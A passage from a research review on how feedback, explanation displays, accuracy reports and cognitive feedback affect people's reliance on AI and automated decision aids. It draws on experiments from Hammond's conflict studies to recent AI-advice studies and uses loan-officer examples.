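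Some participants saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the cues that mattered most to the model across all couples, computed with a method called SHAP. A third group instead saw a chart of the cues that mattered for the couple in question, computed with a method called LIME. After each revised estimate, half the participants in each group also learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

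Outcome feedback raised weight on advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and of the four comparisons, only the one for the overall chart in the first experiment was statistically significant. Participants who got both outcomes and a chart showed no extra effect from the combination.

Estimates became more accurate in all six groups. The table combines both experiments. The figures in brackets are the average change in error among the estimates that improved or got worse.

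| Outcomes shown | Chart | Change in error overall | Estimates improved | Estimates made worse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | −14.6% | 57% (−30.7%) | 21% (+62.3%) | 22% |
| No | Overall (SHAP) | −17.0% | 59% (−34.1%) | 24% (+60.8%) | 17% |
| No | This couple (LIME) | −15.8% | 59% (−34.5%) | 24% (+68.2%) | 17% |
| Yes | None | −18.5% | 57% (−43.3%) | 23% (+71.7%) | 20% |
| Yes | Overall (SHAP) | −22.1% | 58% (−46.7%) | 22% (+71.3%) | 20% |
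| Yes | This couple (LIME) | −21.4% | 59% (−44.9%) | 22% (+73.9%) | 19% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's predictions, since even the group shown neither outcomes nor a chart cut its error by 14.6%. Outcome feedback added about 0.16 standard deviations to the improvement in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment.

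### More trust or better judgment?

The model was more accurate than the participants on average, so they could improve just by moving closer to it, without any idea of when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues make the same point with their signal detection model of advice-taking. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 79% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person sides with the AI in a random half of their disagreements, they are right 69.5% of the time, and siding with it in a random 80% raises that to 75%. But when the AI is wrong and the person's own answer is right, they now reject the AI's answer only 20% of the time instead of 50%.

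In the speed-dating results, 58% of estimates improved and 23% got worse, both in the three pooled groups that saw outcomes and in the three that didn't. Seeing outcomes didn't change how often the model's advice made estimates worse, but it led people to move their estimates further, which made both the improvements and the mistakes larger. The improvements grew more than the mistakes did, which might mean that people moved furthest when the model's advice was good. However, the percentages are averages over different sets of estimates, so they are weak evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

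Ahn and colleagues also tracked how trust in the model changed from one couple to the next. Participants who saw outcomes generally trusted the model more as they went on. But they gave its next prediction less weight if they had moved towards the model and it had turned out to be further from the truth than their own first estimate. Participants who saw no outcomes showed no such drop. Each couple was unrelated to the last, and the model was still more accurate than the participants on average, so the loss of trust was followed by larger errors.

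In this exploratory analysis, participants reacted by changing their threshold for rejecting the model's predictions. To get better at telling its correct predictions from its mistakes, they would have had to notice what the mistakes had in common. Ten predictions from a model with 79% accuracy contain about two mistakes, hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

Seeing outcomes can lower trust as well as raise it. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Each person got advice from one of two models, both 66% accurate. Some participants saw the outcomes of the first 15 cases, and nobody saw outcomes for the next 15. In one comparison, people who had seen outcomes agreed with the model in 66% of the later cases, compared with 76% for those who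 hadn't.

The loss of trust may have had more to do with the choice of cases than with the models. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the first 15 cases. One model was wrong each time, so together they averaged 50% on those cases, well below their usual accuracy. A bank would give its officers a similarly poor impression of its model if it reported back to them only on disputed applications.

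*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested outcome feedback with language models that argue for their answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the two extremes apart. The always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time, and the always-wrong one 21%.

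A good record then made the assistant's errors more persuasive. In the first experiment, 24 people talked to an assistant that had been right four times and now argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an estimated 46 points. Among everyone whose assistant had been right four times, including those who then heard it defend a true answer, the estimated shift towards the assistant's answer was 45 points. These people had learned how much to trust the assistant overall, but not how to tell when it was wrong. Across the experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident of their own answer.

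People can learn when to doubt an AI if each answer carries some clue to whether it is right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and the AI stated its confidence in each. When the AI was overconfident, participants at first caught only 38% of its wrong answers. By the late trials they caught 81%, and they wrongly rejected only 8% of the right ones. Greater suspicion alone could not have produced those final figures, which correspond to a d' of about 2.3.

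### Reports on accuracy

An overseer can also receive a summary of their own or the AI's accuracy over many cases, where the luck of single results largely cancels out. Sieck and Arkes tried this after outcome feedback had failed to make their students less overconfident. In their second experiment, after 120 cases, some of the 148 participants saw bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their percentage of correct answers. One graph covered only the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. For each graph, they had to say whether they were overconfident. This feedback made no difference to their confidence, accuracy or use of the equation.

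The third experiment made the graphs harder to ignore. After judging 60 cases alone, participants had to recall their average confidence and percentage correct and work out how far to adjust their confidence. They then judged new cases with the equation available. They opened it on 68% of cases, compared with 48% for participants without this feedback. The group that received feedback also matched the equation's verdicts more often (87% against 78%) and was right more often (68% against 64%).

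If the equation was again right on about 74% of cases, these averages imply that the feedback cut the false-alarm rate from about 22% to 13% and the catch rate from about 23% to 13%. The participants had learned that their own judgment was poor, so they deferred more. Deferring is sensible when the equation is more accurate than they are and nobody can tell where it fails, but it leaves more of the equation's errors uncorrected.

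Feedback may influence experienced professionals less. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, recruited 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience. Participants chose one candidate from each of 20 imaginary pairs, based on two test scores and an interview score, and could use a formula to combine the scores. After each choice, they saw the error in their own predictions of the candidates' performance, the error in the formula's predictions, both, or neither. The feedback did not significantly change how often they chose the formula's candidate or how closely their predictions followed the formula's.

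In both studies, the aid was better than the person nearly everywhere, but *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) used an aid that was better only on hard cases. Participants judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and little better than chance on hard ones. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, as the instructions explained, so participants did best to ask for its advice on hard displays and ignore it on easy ones.

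In the second experiment, 162 participants asked the algorithm for advice on 30% to 40% of hard displays and 8% of easy ones. After every 80 displays, some received a summary of how well they had done on each kind. The summary had no overall effect on how often they asked for advice. But among participants who hadn't practised on hard displays, those who got the summary asked on 15% of displays, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants may have used the summary to track their own improvement, though it was meant to show them that the algorithm was better. A third experiment added the algorithm's score to the summary and gave some participants an explicit hint to use the algorithm on every hard display. Those given the hint still asked for advice on only 56% of hard displays.

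Participants who asked for advice on an easy display accepted nearly all the right recommendations and were much more willing to overrule the wrong ones. On hard displays, they accepted at least 83% of the advice on average, whether it was right or wrong. They could catch the algorithm's errors when they could see the answer for themselves, but the summaries couldn't give them that ability on displays that were too hard for them.

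Accurate beliefs about an AI may not change behaviour much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants received figures on how often an AI was right. When the AI made one of its two possible recommendations, it was right 73% of the time. Informed participants later estimated this rate at 71% on average and uninformed participants at 65%, but both groups adjusted their judgments to the AI's recommendations in almost the same way.

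### When outcomes are late or missing

Many overseers learn outcomes years late or never, as with the bank's rejected applicants. Without outcomes, people may be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, while the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

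An overseer can still observe how often the AI agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people treat agreement as a sign of quality. They asked 301 people to predict speed-dating results, starting with 20 cases on which most people felt sure of their answer. The model gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. The researchers arranged its mistakes so that it was right 70% of the time in every group, and participants saw no outcomes.

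All groups then received the same advice on ten cases that people felt unsure about. When the model disagreed with their first answer, people in the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than people in the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. People in groups with higher agreement relied on the model more, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Agreement carries some information about a model's accuracy. If an officer is right 70% of the time and a model makes independent errors, the two will agree on 66% of applications when the model is 90% accurate and on 50% when it is 50% accurate. But a model that copied the officer's policy exactly would always agree with the officer while being right only 70% of the time. An officer who judged by agreement would prefer the copy to the model with 90% accuracy, and would catch none of the copy's errors. Lu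 and Yin warn of this risk with models that share people's biases.

Later evidence for the effect is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues varied how much the AI agreed with people on cases they were unsure about, and found little effect on reliance. Among people who saw no outcomes, reliance rose somewhat between low and medium agreement but did not clearly rise further at high agreement. Agreement also made people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they saw no outcomes. The difference from Lu and Yin's result makes sense if people treat their own answer as the truth when they feel sure of it, because an AI that contradicts them then seems obviously wrong.

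A single accuracy figure may be enough to stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 new participants, who learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then relied more on the model with the higher score, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. A bank could calculate such a figure from old loans without waiting years for new results. Loan officers could use it to decide how much to trust the model, but not which of its recommendations to reject.

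## Showing people each other's cue weights: the conflict experiments

A loan officer can use outcomes and accuracy figures to decide how far to trust another judge, but not to learn why the two of them read the same file differently. Starting in the mid-1960s, Hammond and other psychologists studied such disagreements by giving pairs of people different cue weights and then requiring them to agree. Later experiments tested whether showing people each other's weights helped. Many of these studies measured whether people came to agree, but only some also measured whether their judgments became more accurate.

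### Two people with different training

In Hammond's standard experiment, which Dhami and Olsson describe step by step, two people first learn a judgment task separately. The experimenter arranges the training so that one learns to rely on, say, debt and the other on job history. The experimenter then brings them together to judge new cases as a team, without telling them that they have learned different rules. Each new case goes through the same steps:

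1. Both people study the cues, make a judgment alone and announce it.
2. If the judgments differ, they discuss the case until they can accept a joint judgment.
3. Each person reconsiders and records a private judgment that the partner never sees.
4. If the task has a true answer, the experimenter reveals it.

The private judgment helps researchers tell whether someone was persuaded or just being polite. Suppose one person announces a score of 80, the other 40, and they settle on 60. If the first person then privately writes 80 again, the discussion has changed the joint verdict but not that person's mind. Over many cases, researchers can compare the two people's judgments with each other to see whether they are growing more alike, and with the true answers to see whether either person is learning the task.

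The new cases usually follow a rule that neither person has learned, so both have to adjust. In one variant, the cases follow the rule that one person already knows, so only the other has to adjust.

Neither person gains anything by winning the argument, so any conflict should come from how they think about the task. The drawback is that the experimenter has created the conflict. The psychologist Leon Rappoport warned in 1969 that differences people bring from their own lives might not follow the same pattern. Berndt Brehmer reported in a 1976 review that many of the laboratory findings had also appeared in real tasks.

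### Converging policies, persistent disagreement

Brehmer ran a long series of these experiments, including those in which people's policies converged but they kept disagreeing because they applied those policies less and less consistently. He attributed this inconsistency to people giving up their old weights faster than they take up new ones. Someone who has just decided to care less about debt hasn't yet learned to use job history consistently, so for a while neither cue explains much of their verdicts.

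Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose two officers score applicants on two uncorrelated cues, debt and job history, with both cues and scores on a standardised scale. One officer starts with a weight of 0.9 on debt and 0.3 on job history, and the other has the reverse. After some discussion, each has cut the weight on their favourite cue to 0.6 but raised the weight on the other only to 0.4. The agreement equation, with C set to zero, then gives these figures:

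| | At the start | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own favourite cue | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weight on the partner's favourite cue | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Policy similarity (G) | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Each officer's consistency (R) | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Agreement (rA) | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The officers now have nearly the same policy but agree slightly less than before. If they had stayed as consistent as they were at the start, their agreement would have risen to 0.83. A manager who saw only the verdicts would probably conclude that neither had listened to the other and send them back to argue about the weights, which they have almost settled.

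Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict in this research than differences in policy did. People were less consistent in less predictable tasks, which Brehmer attributed to their changing their policies in response to noisy answers.

The loss of consistency may be temporary, though. Two later studies summarised by Dhami and Olsson (McCarthy, 1977; Alexander, 1979) found that consistency and policy similarity both rose as pairs continued to work together. McCarthy also found that people first assumed their partner's policy was like their own. This would make early disagreements hard to understand, because the partner would seem to be misreading the file.

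### When the better judge prevails

Brehmer's experiments suggest that people change their policies mainly to be right, and compromise when they can't tell what is right. If one person had learned the best policy and the task was highly predictable, the other person learned it from them. In less predictable tasks, both people, including the one with the correct policy, began by relying less on their original policies. When they were shown the true answers, the better-trained person soon returned to the correct policy and the partner improved too. Without the answers, they often compromised, which reduced the conflict without visibly reducing accuracy.

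Lending is unpredictable and outcomes are known only years later, so two loan officers would probably compromise. This might change how accurate each of them is, since in the earlier example the verdicts of the judge with the right weights correlated 0.59 with repayment and the other judge's only 0.21.

If two officers with those policies both adopt the average, with weights of (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) on years in the job, income and low debt, and apply it just as consistently, the correlation becomes 0.48 for each of them. The weaker officer's correlation more than doubles, while the better officer's falls. Their average rises from 0.40 to 0.48, so compromise is sensible when nobody knows whose weights are right. But their agreement rises from 0.35 to 0.96, and a bank that tracked only agreement would not notice that its better judge had become less accurate.

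### POLICY and the labour dispute

In these experiments, people had to work out each other's policies from verdicts and conversation. Hammond and Brehmer thought a computer could improve on this, and in 1973 they described an interactive program called POLICY, originally COGNOGRAPH. It let people who disagreed express, compare and change their policies, and see how each change would affect the conflict. For instance, two loan officers could see whether they would still disagree if one of them gave debt more weight.

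POLICY also aimed to teach people to apply a new policy consistently, so it addressed both sources of disagreement. But Dhami and Olsson, citing a 1988 review, note that nobody had tested empirically whether it worked.

Also in 1973, Balke, Hammond and Meyer applied cognitive feedback to relations between labour and management. They argued that two people trying to reach a joint decision are unlikely to know how far their policies differ. In a labour dispute, each side judges how desirable each possible settlement would be, so there is no true answer to discover. Each side needs to predict what the other would accept. Dhami and Mumpower cite the study as evidence that cognitive feedback speeds up the reduction of conflict, but it can't show that anyone's judgment became more accurate.

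### Seeing weights or seeing only verdicts

Sengupta and Te'eni (1993), in *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS* (group decision support systems), tested whether people resolve disagreements better when they can see each other's weights as well as verdicts. They asked 90 students, in 30 groups of three, to rate job applicants based on work experience, test scores and education.

During training, each student rated 60 applicants and, after each one, saw the rating of an imaginary expert committee. The committee's weights differed between students in the same group. For example, one student learned to give work experience a weight of 0.8 and the other two cues 0.1 each, while another learned to give education 0.8.

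The groups then rated four rounds of ten new applicants. In each round, the students first rated the applicants separately. They could look at the others' ratings and revise their own as often as they liked, and then the three of them agreed on a group rating for each applicant. In 15 groups, the screen also displayed each member's weights and consistency, and how closely each pair of policies matched. It showed the rating each student would have given by applying their own weights perfectly next to the rating they actually gave.

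The table shows the average policy similarity and consistency in each round. The agreement figures are rough estimates calculated from those averages, again with C set to zero.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity, weights shown | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Policy similarity, only verdicts shown | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Consistency, weights shown | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
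| Consistency, only verdicts shown | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Implied agreement, weights shown | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Implied agreement, only verdicts shown | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Students who saw only verdicts followed Brehmer's pattern. Between the first two rounds their policies grew more alike, but their consistency fell so much that they probably agreed less. Their consistency then recovered, which again suggests that people lose consistency while they are changing their weights. Students who saw the weights showed no such drop in consistency.

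The display made little difference to the students' policies. Policies were slightly more similar in every round in groups that saw the weights, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Students could apparently infer enough from each other's ratings to move towards a common policy.

Copying and extra time could explain the gain in consistency. The screen showed the ratings that a perfectly consistent version of the student would have given, so a student could raise their score by copying them. Students with the display also spent about ten minutes per round on their ratings, compared with about four for the others. They went through the ratings 3.5 times per round on average, compared with 1.9, and spent longer on each pass (176 seconds against 136).

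Seeing the weights did change how groups talked about the applicants. Groups with the display more often agreed on a set of weights first and derived the ratings from it, while the other groups tended to negotiate the ratings directly. Twelve of the 15 groups with the display adopted an explicit decision rule, compared with seven of the groups without it.

These results don't show whether the ratings improved. The applicants in the four main rounds had no true ratings, so a group that agreed on a poor set of weights would have scored as well as one that agreed on a good set.

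### Groups whose accuracy could be checked

In *Social judgment analysis and small group decision making*, Harmon and Rohrbaugh (1990) did measure accuracy. They put 275 students, who already had different policies, into groups of three to six. In some groups, every member saw cognitive feedback for the whole group. In others, members saw only their own feedback, or none. Each group then agreed on a policy, and its members later judged cases individually.

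Disagreement fell sharply in all the groups, but most in those whose members had seen everyone's feedback. Those members also made more accurate individual judgments afterwards than members of the other groups. Members who saw only their own feedback did no better than those who saw none.

The policies that the groups agreed on were equally accurate however much feedback the members had seen, and about as accurate as the group's second-best member. So individuals learned something about the task from the full exchange of feedback, but it didn't help them combine what they knew into a better joint policy.

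Harmon and Rohrbaugh measured how much people disagreed, while Sengupta and Te'eni tested whether people's policies became more similar, which may explain why their results on agreement seem to contradict each other. A display that only makes people more consistent will reduce their disagreement without bringing their policies any closer. Sengupta and Te'eni's 1993 study also had only 15 groups in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on policy similarity.

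One experiment did produce groups that outperformed their best member. In 1994, Reagan-Cirincione gave people cognitive feedback, let them revise their weights and put them in groups of four or five with differing views. A facilitator and a computer analyst guided the discussion while the group agreed on weights, saw feedback on the resulting judgments and revised them. According to Dhami and Olsson, the feedback people received before joining a group had not made them more accurate. The improvement came during the guided discussion, but it combined so many kinds of help that we can't tell which of them mattered.

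The structure of the discussion may explain much of the gain in agreement. In a 1998 study, Harmon found that groups agreed more when they had to build a common policy step by step than when they discussed the cases in the ordinary way. The benefit came from imposing that structure, not from the computer-generated feedback.

In his influential 1984 book on groups, Joseph McGrath cited a 1979 experiment by Rohrbaugh and concluded that cognitive feedback was not very effective at improving group judgment. He also complained that most of the conflict research used groups of only two people, and that its methods were very elaborate. The 1990 results support his scepticism about groups' joint judgments, but not about what individual members can learn.

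### The part of the feedback that improves accuracy

Cognitive feedback had looked more promising in experiments on individuals. In 1965 Todd and Hammond had people judge eight blocks of 25 cases. For each block, they told some people how accurate they had been, how they had used each cue and how each cue related to the outcome. These people became more accurate than those who received only outcome feedback. But they received several kinds of information at once, and any of them might have made the difference.

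Another experiment from that year isolated the effect of information about the task. Hammond and Summers gave participants two cues, one with a straight-line relation to the outcome and the other with a curved one. They told one group nothing about these relations in advance, told a second that one was straight and the other curved, and told a third which was which as well. All three groups improved over 100 cases, but the third became the most accurate and was more likely to learn to use the curved cue.

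A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that task information was responsible for the improvements in this literature. Balzer and colleagues tested that idea in a 1992 experiment, in which 133 students predicted how many games major league baseball teams had won and made the predictions again a week later. Before the second round, one group got task information, another got information about their own policies, a third got both, and a fourth got both and also learned how well their policies matched the task. A fifth group got no feedback.

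Task information accounted for all of the improvement, and adding the other two components gained nothing. Yet the groups did not differ in how understandable or helpful they found the feedback. Students who learned nothing useful from it were apparently about as satisfied as those who did, which is a reason not to judge a display by whether overseers like it.

Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students. They also varied whether the feedback appeared as text and numbers or as graphs, and whether it included additional elaboration. Task information was again necessary for improvement, and the presentation made little difference. In their larger collection of studies, Karelaia and Hogarth similarly found task information more useful than either outcomes or information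 about the judge's policy alone.

This makes sense, because a person who learns that they give a team's batting average half the weight still doesn't know whether half is too much. Task information provides the missing standard, but calculating it requires the outcomes of many past cases. The bank could do this for the kinds of loans it already makes, but not for a new kind.

No group in the baseball experiments saw another person's weights, which are what two disagreeing officers would show each other. Seeing those weights improves accuracy only if the other person knows something about the task. Dhami and Mumpower distinguish learning about another person (becoming able to predict their judgments) from learning from them (becoming better at the task). Learning from someone requires some understanding of how they judge, but one officer could learn to predict the other perfectly without becoming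 any better at predicting repayment.

In an early experiment by Hammond and his colleagues, paired participants could predict each other's judgments quite well, and they learned more about partners who were more consistent. But showing people each other's policies doesn't guarantee that they will get better at predicting each other's judgments. In a 1984 case study of one married couple, Dhir and Markman gave both spouses feedback on their own and each other's policies. The husband then became better at predicting his wife's judgments, but she became worse at predicting his.

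### Bargaining, where the other side's weights are the answer

In a negotiation, learning about the other person can directly improve the result. Suppose an employer and a recruit are bargaining over salary and start date. Getting their preferred salary is worth 80 points to the recruit, and getting their preferred start date is worth 20. For the employer, these values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If the recruit gets their preferred salary and the employer gets their preferred start date, each gets 80. Negotiation researchers call this an integrative agreement, and the two are more likely to find it if each knows what the other cares about.

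In *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994), pairs of people completed four bargaining tasks. After each task, some participants received a full description of their opponent's interests in that task. Others learned only what the opponent had ended up with, and a control group received no information about the opponent.

Participants who received the full diagnosis judged their opponents' interests more accurately and reached more integrative agreements in later tasks. Learning only the opponent's result improved neither. A result is hard to interpret because many combinations of interests could have produced it. An employer who learns that the recruit scored 50 points can't tell whether the recruit cared mostly about salary, mostly about the start date or equally about both.

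This is one of the clearest cases in which showing people decision structure worked better than showing them results. But participants had to judge their opponent's interests, so a diagnosis of those interests was task information in Balzer and colleagues' sense. When two officers assess a borrower, they are judging the borrower, so neither officer's weights are task information. The experiment supports showing people how the other party decides when they need to know that party's priorities. It gives less reason to expect that seeing a colleague's weights will improve an estimate of something else.

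### Knowing that the other person thinks differently

People who disagree about a decision may be thinking about it in similar terms or in quite different ones. *Exposure to the Views of Opposing Others with Latent Cognitive Differences* (2023) reports an experiment on how this affects persuasion among 1,000 people with management experience. Participants first picked the four words they most associated with "leader" from each of six lists of eight. They then chose between two responses to a leadership dilemma, read an argument from someone who had made the opposite choice, and answered again.

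An algorithm selected an argument by someone whose word associations were either similar to the participant's or different. Half the participants saw only the argument. The other half also saw a number showing how much their associations overlapped with the writer's, and were told whether it was above or below average.

When participants knew nothing about the writer, 31% changed their decision after reading an argument from someone with different associations, compared with 21% for someone with similar ones. The study's proposed explanation is that people who think differently are more likely to offer an argument the reader hasn't already considered, and a smaller follow-up experiment supported this. When participants saw how much their associations overlapped with the writer's, the pattern reversed, with 24% changing their decision for a writer with different associations and 32% for a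 similar one. The reversed gap was not quite statistically significant, but showing the overlap did significantly change the original gap.

About 26% of people changed their decision without seeing the overlap and 28% did after seeing it, so showing it did not make people more stubborn in general. It seems to have shifted their openness towards people who thought like them, whose arguments were less likely to be new. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either group made better decisions. But if the less familiar arguments were also more useful, the display would have made decisions worse.

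The participants never saw how the writer's associations differed from theirs. An officer who sees that a colleague gives debt twice as much weight can ask whether that is reasonable, but a low similarity score doesn't show the officer what differs. Sengupta and Te'eni's screen showed both the weights and a bar for how closely each pair matched. It might be better to leave out the bar for officers who are meant to learn from each other's differences.

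## Showing people how an automated judge weighs its cues

In the conflict experiments, either person could change their mind. A bank's model doesn't change its policy because a loan officer objects, so if the two are to agree more often, the officer has to do all the moving. Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, turned Hammond's experiment into a method for studying disagreements of this kind. A person works through three phases with an automated judge:

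| Phase | What the person does | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Judges cases alone | Accuracy, consistency and use of the cues |
| Interaction | Judges each case alone, sees the machine's judgment, then revises | Conflict, compromise and adaptation |
| Prediction | Judges each case, then predicts the machine's judgment | Accuracy of the predictions, actual similarity and assumed similarity |

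Conflict is how much the person's first judgments differ from the machine's. Compromise is how far the person's revised judgments move towards the machine's, a measure similar to weight on advice. Adaptation is how much closer the person's first judgments get to the machine's over time.

Suppose an officer scores an applicant at 80, sees the model's score of 40 and settles on 50, which is a large compromise. If the officer still starts near 80 on similar applicants a month later, they haven't adapted. Their first opinion is still independent, so it can be a warning that the model is wrong. An officer who has fully adapted will have the same blind spots as the model.

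The book chapter *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (2012) also distinguishes actual from assumed similarity. Actual similarity measures how closely a person's judgments match the machine's, and assumed similarity measures how closely they match the person's predictions of the machine's judgments. If an officer's actual similarity to the model is 0.5 but their assumed similarity is 0.9, the officer overestimates how closely the model's judgments of applicants match their own.

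### Aircraft on a collision course

Bass and Pritchett tried the method on 16 people with a simplified air-traffic task, which Yoon, He and Bolton describe in detail in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*. Participants watched a cockpit display with their own aircraft at the centre and another aircraft approaching at the same altitude. After 15 to 30 seconds, they estimated the probability that it would come within five nautical miles of their own. The readings of the other aircraft's speed, heading and position contained random errors. The researchers calculated the true probability from the aircraft's paths and the typical size of those errors.

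Bass and Pritchett varied whether participants trained with sensor noise and whether the display later showed information about the automation's strategy. The strategy information changed how much participants conflicted and compromised with the automation. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those who made better judgments alone were better at predicting its judgments.

That last result doesn't necessarily mean that the better judges understood the automation. If the automation was accurate, anyone who could read the situation well would have come close to its answer without knowing its strategy. An earlier paper on the method, also called *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2002), gives some support to this reading. Better judges tended to overestimate how close their own judgments were to the automation's, as people would if they predicted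 the machine by assuming it agreed with them. An overseer who predicts an AI this way will do well until the AI makes a mistake.

The participants were also beginners. Yoon and colleagues reanalysed the first 45 judgments of six of them, made before they saw the automation's answers, and found low accuracy. Two of the six, the least accurate, behaved as if an aircraft that would pass further away was more dangerous. Someone making that mistake could learn a lot about the task from seeing the automation's strategy, without learning where the automation goes wrong.

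People may get better at such a task without seeing the automation's strategy. Baumgart, in *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction* (2012), compared kinds of help in an air-traffic task and in judging the quality of care for patients with high blood pressure. In both, people were more accurate when the display helped them understand what the cues meant than when it only helped them perceive them. Most of the difference came from greater consistency, and little from knowing more about the task. In the medical task, people who saw an automated assessment agreed with one another less than people who saw only the cues, perhaps because some relied on the assessment more than others.

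### Compensating for a poor aid

A strategy display shows how an aid works but not how well it works. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust with decision aids*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) tested information that covered both. Participants identified aircraft with the help of automated aids of varying quality. Seong and Bisantz also gave some of them feedback about the aid, which they derived from the lens model and call meta-information.

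*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the framework behind this research, describes such information as covering an automated judge's policy and performance. People get it before they judge a case, so they can use it on that case.

Participants with the meta-information performed significantly better than those without it. They could compensate for a poor aid, and their trust better matched the aid's quality. The result with poor aids is the most relevant to oversight, because a display that only made people more willing to accept an aid's answers could have improved their accuracy with a good aid but would have reduced it with a poor one.

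These results can't show, though, whether people discounted all of a poor aid's answers or learned which ones to doubt. An overseer of an AI that is usually right needs to know which answers to doubt, because the overseer would lose a lot of good advice by discounting them all.

### The model's weights and the best weights

Information about how well an aid's weights fit the task can, in principle, show which answers to doubt. Suppose the bank's model gives years in the job, income and low debt weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An officer who sees this list knows that the model ignores job history, but not whether ignoring it is a mistake. Now suppose the screen also shows the best weights for predicting repayment, estimated from past loans:

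| | Years in job | Income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Best weights for predicting repayment | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The officer can now see that the model is too harsh on people with long job histories and too lenient on people who have just started work. For example, an applicant might have an average income but be 1.5 standard deviations above average on years in the job and one standard deviation below average on low debt. The model's score is −0.80, so it recommends rejection. The best weights give 0.72 − 0.64 = 0.08, just enough to approve.

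The officer could catch about 10 of the model's 32 errors in every 100 applications this way, while wrongly disputing about 7 of its 68 correct recommendations, for a d' of about 0.75. This estimate assumes that the officer overrules the model exactly when the two sets of weights give opposite verdicts, which happens on about 16 applications in 100. It again assumes that scores follow bell curves, that half of all applicants would repay and that each set of weights approves half. It also assumes that the best weights' scores correlate 0.6 with repayment, and that the officer and the model both apply their weights perfectly. Most of the model's errors get through because repayment depends so much on things that aren't in the file.

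The comparison has to be cue by cue, because a single figure for the overall match wouldn't show the officer where the model goes wrong. Here the policy similarity (G) between the model and the best weights is 0.87, from which the officer could learn only that the model is fairly good. The comparison also has to include the task information, the part of the feedback that accounted for all of the improvement in the baseball experiments.

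An obvious objection is that if the bank knows the best weights, it should put them in the model, leaving the officer nothing to correct. Showing the mismatch makes more sense when the bank has bought a model it can't change. It could also help when the officer knows something the model doesn't, such as why the applicant left her last job, and needs to judge how much that should count.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

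An overseer may not need to see the weights. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) told people how accurate an AI was on cases like the one they were judging. The 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on census details such as age, education and hours worked. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right about 80% of the time.

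To find the forest's weak spots, the researchers trained another decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right about a given person. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions. The researchers calculated how often the forest had been right in each group and showed participants this figure beside the AI's answer. For example, the screen might show an overall accuracy of 80% and an accuracy of 82.5% for similar individuals. The researchers didn't show the tree itself because they thought it would overwhelm people, so participants could see where the AI was weak but weren't told why.

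A control group of participants worked without the AI. Four other groups saw its answers. One saw only the answers, one was also told that the AI was right 80% of the time, one also saw its confidence in each answer, and one also saw its accuracy on similar people. Everyone did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned the true answer after each. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 scored cases. The confidence and accuracy figures were below 80% for four of these errors, which was a useful warning, but were misleadingly high for the other four.

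The average scores in the table come directly from the study. The other rows are rough estimates calculated from its regressions, for a participant of average age who got 7.5 of the ten practice cases right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Nothing more | Overall accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
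| Catch rate, figure low | 37% | 30% | 49% | 51% |
| Catch rate, figure misleadingly high | 16% | 12% | 6% | 9% |
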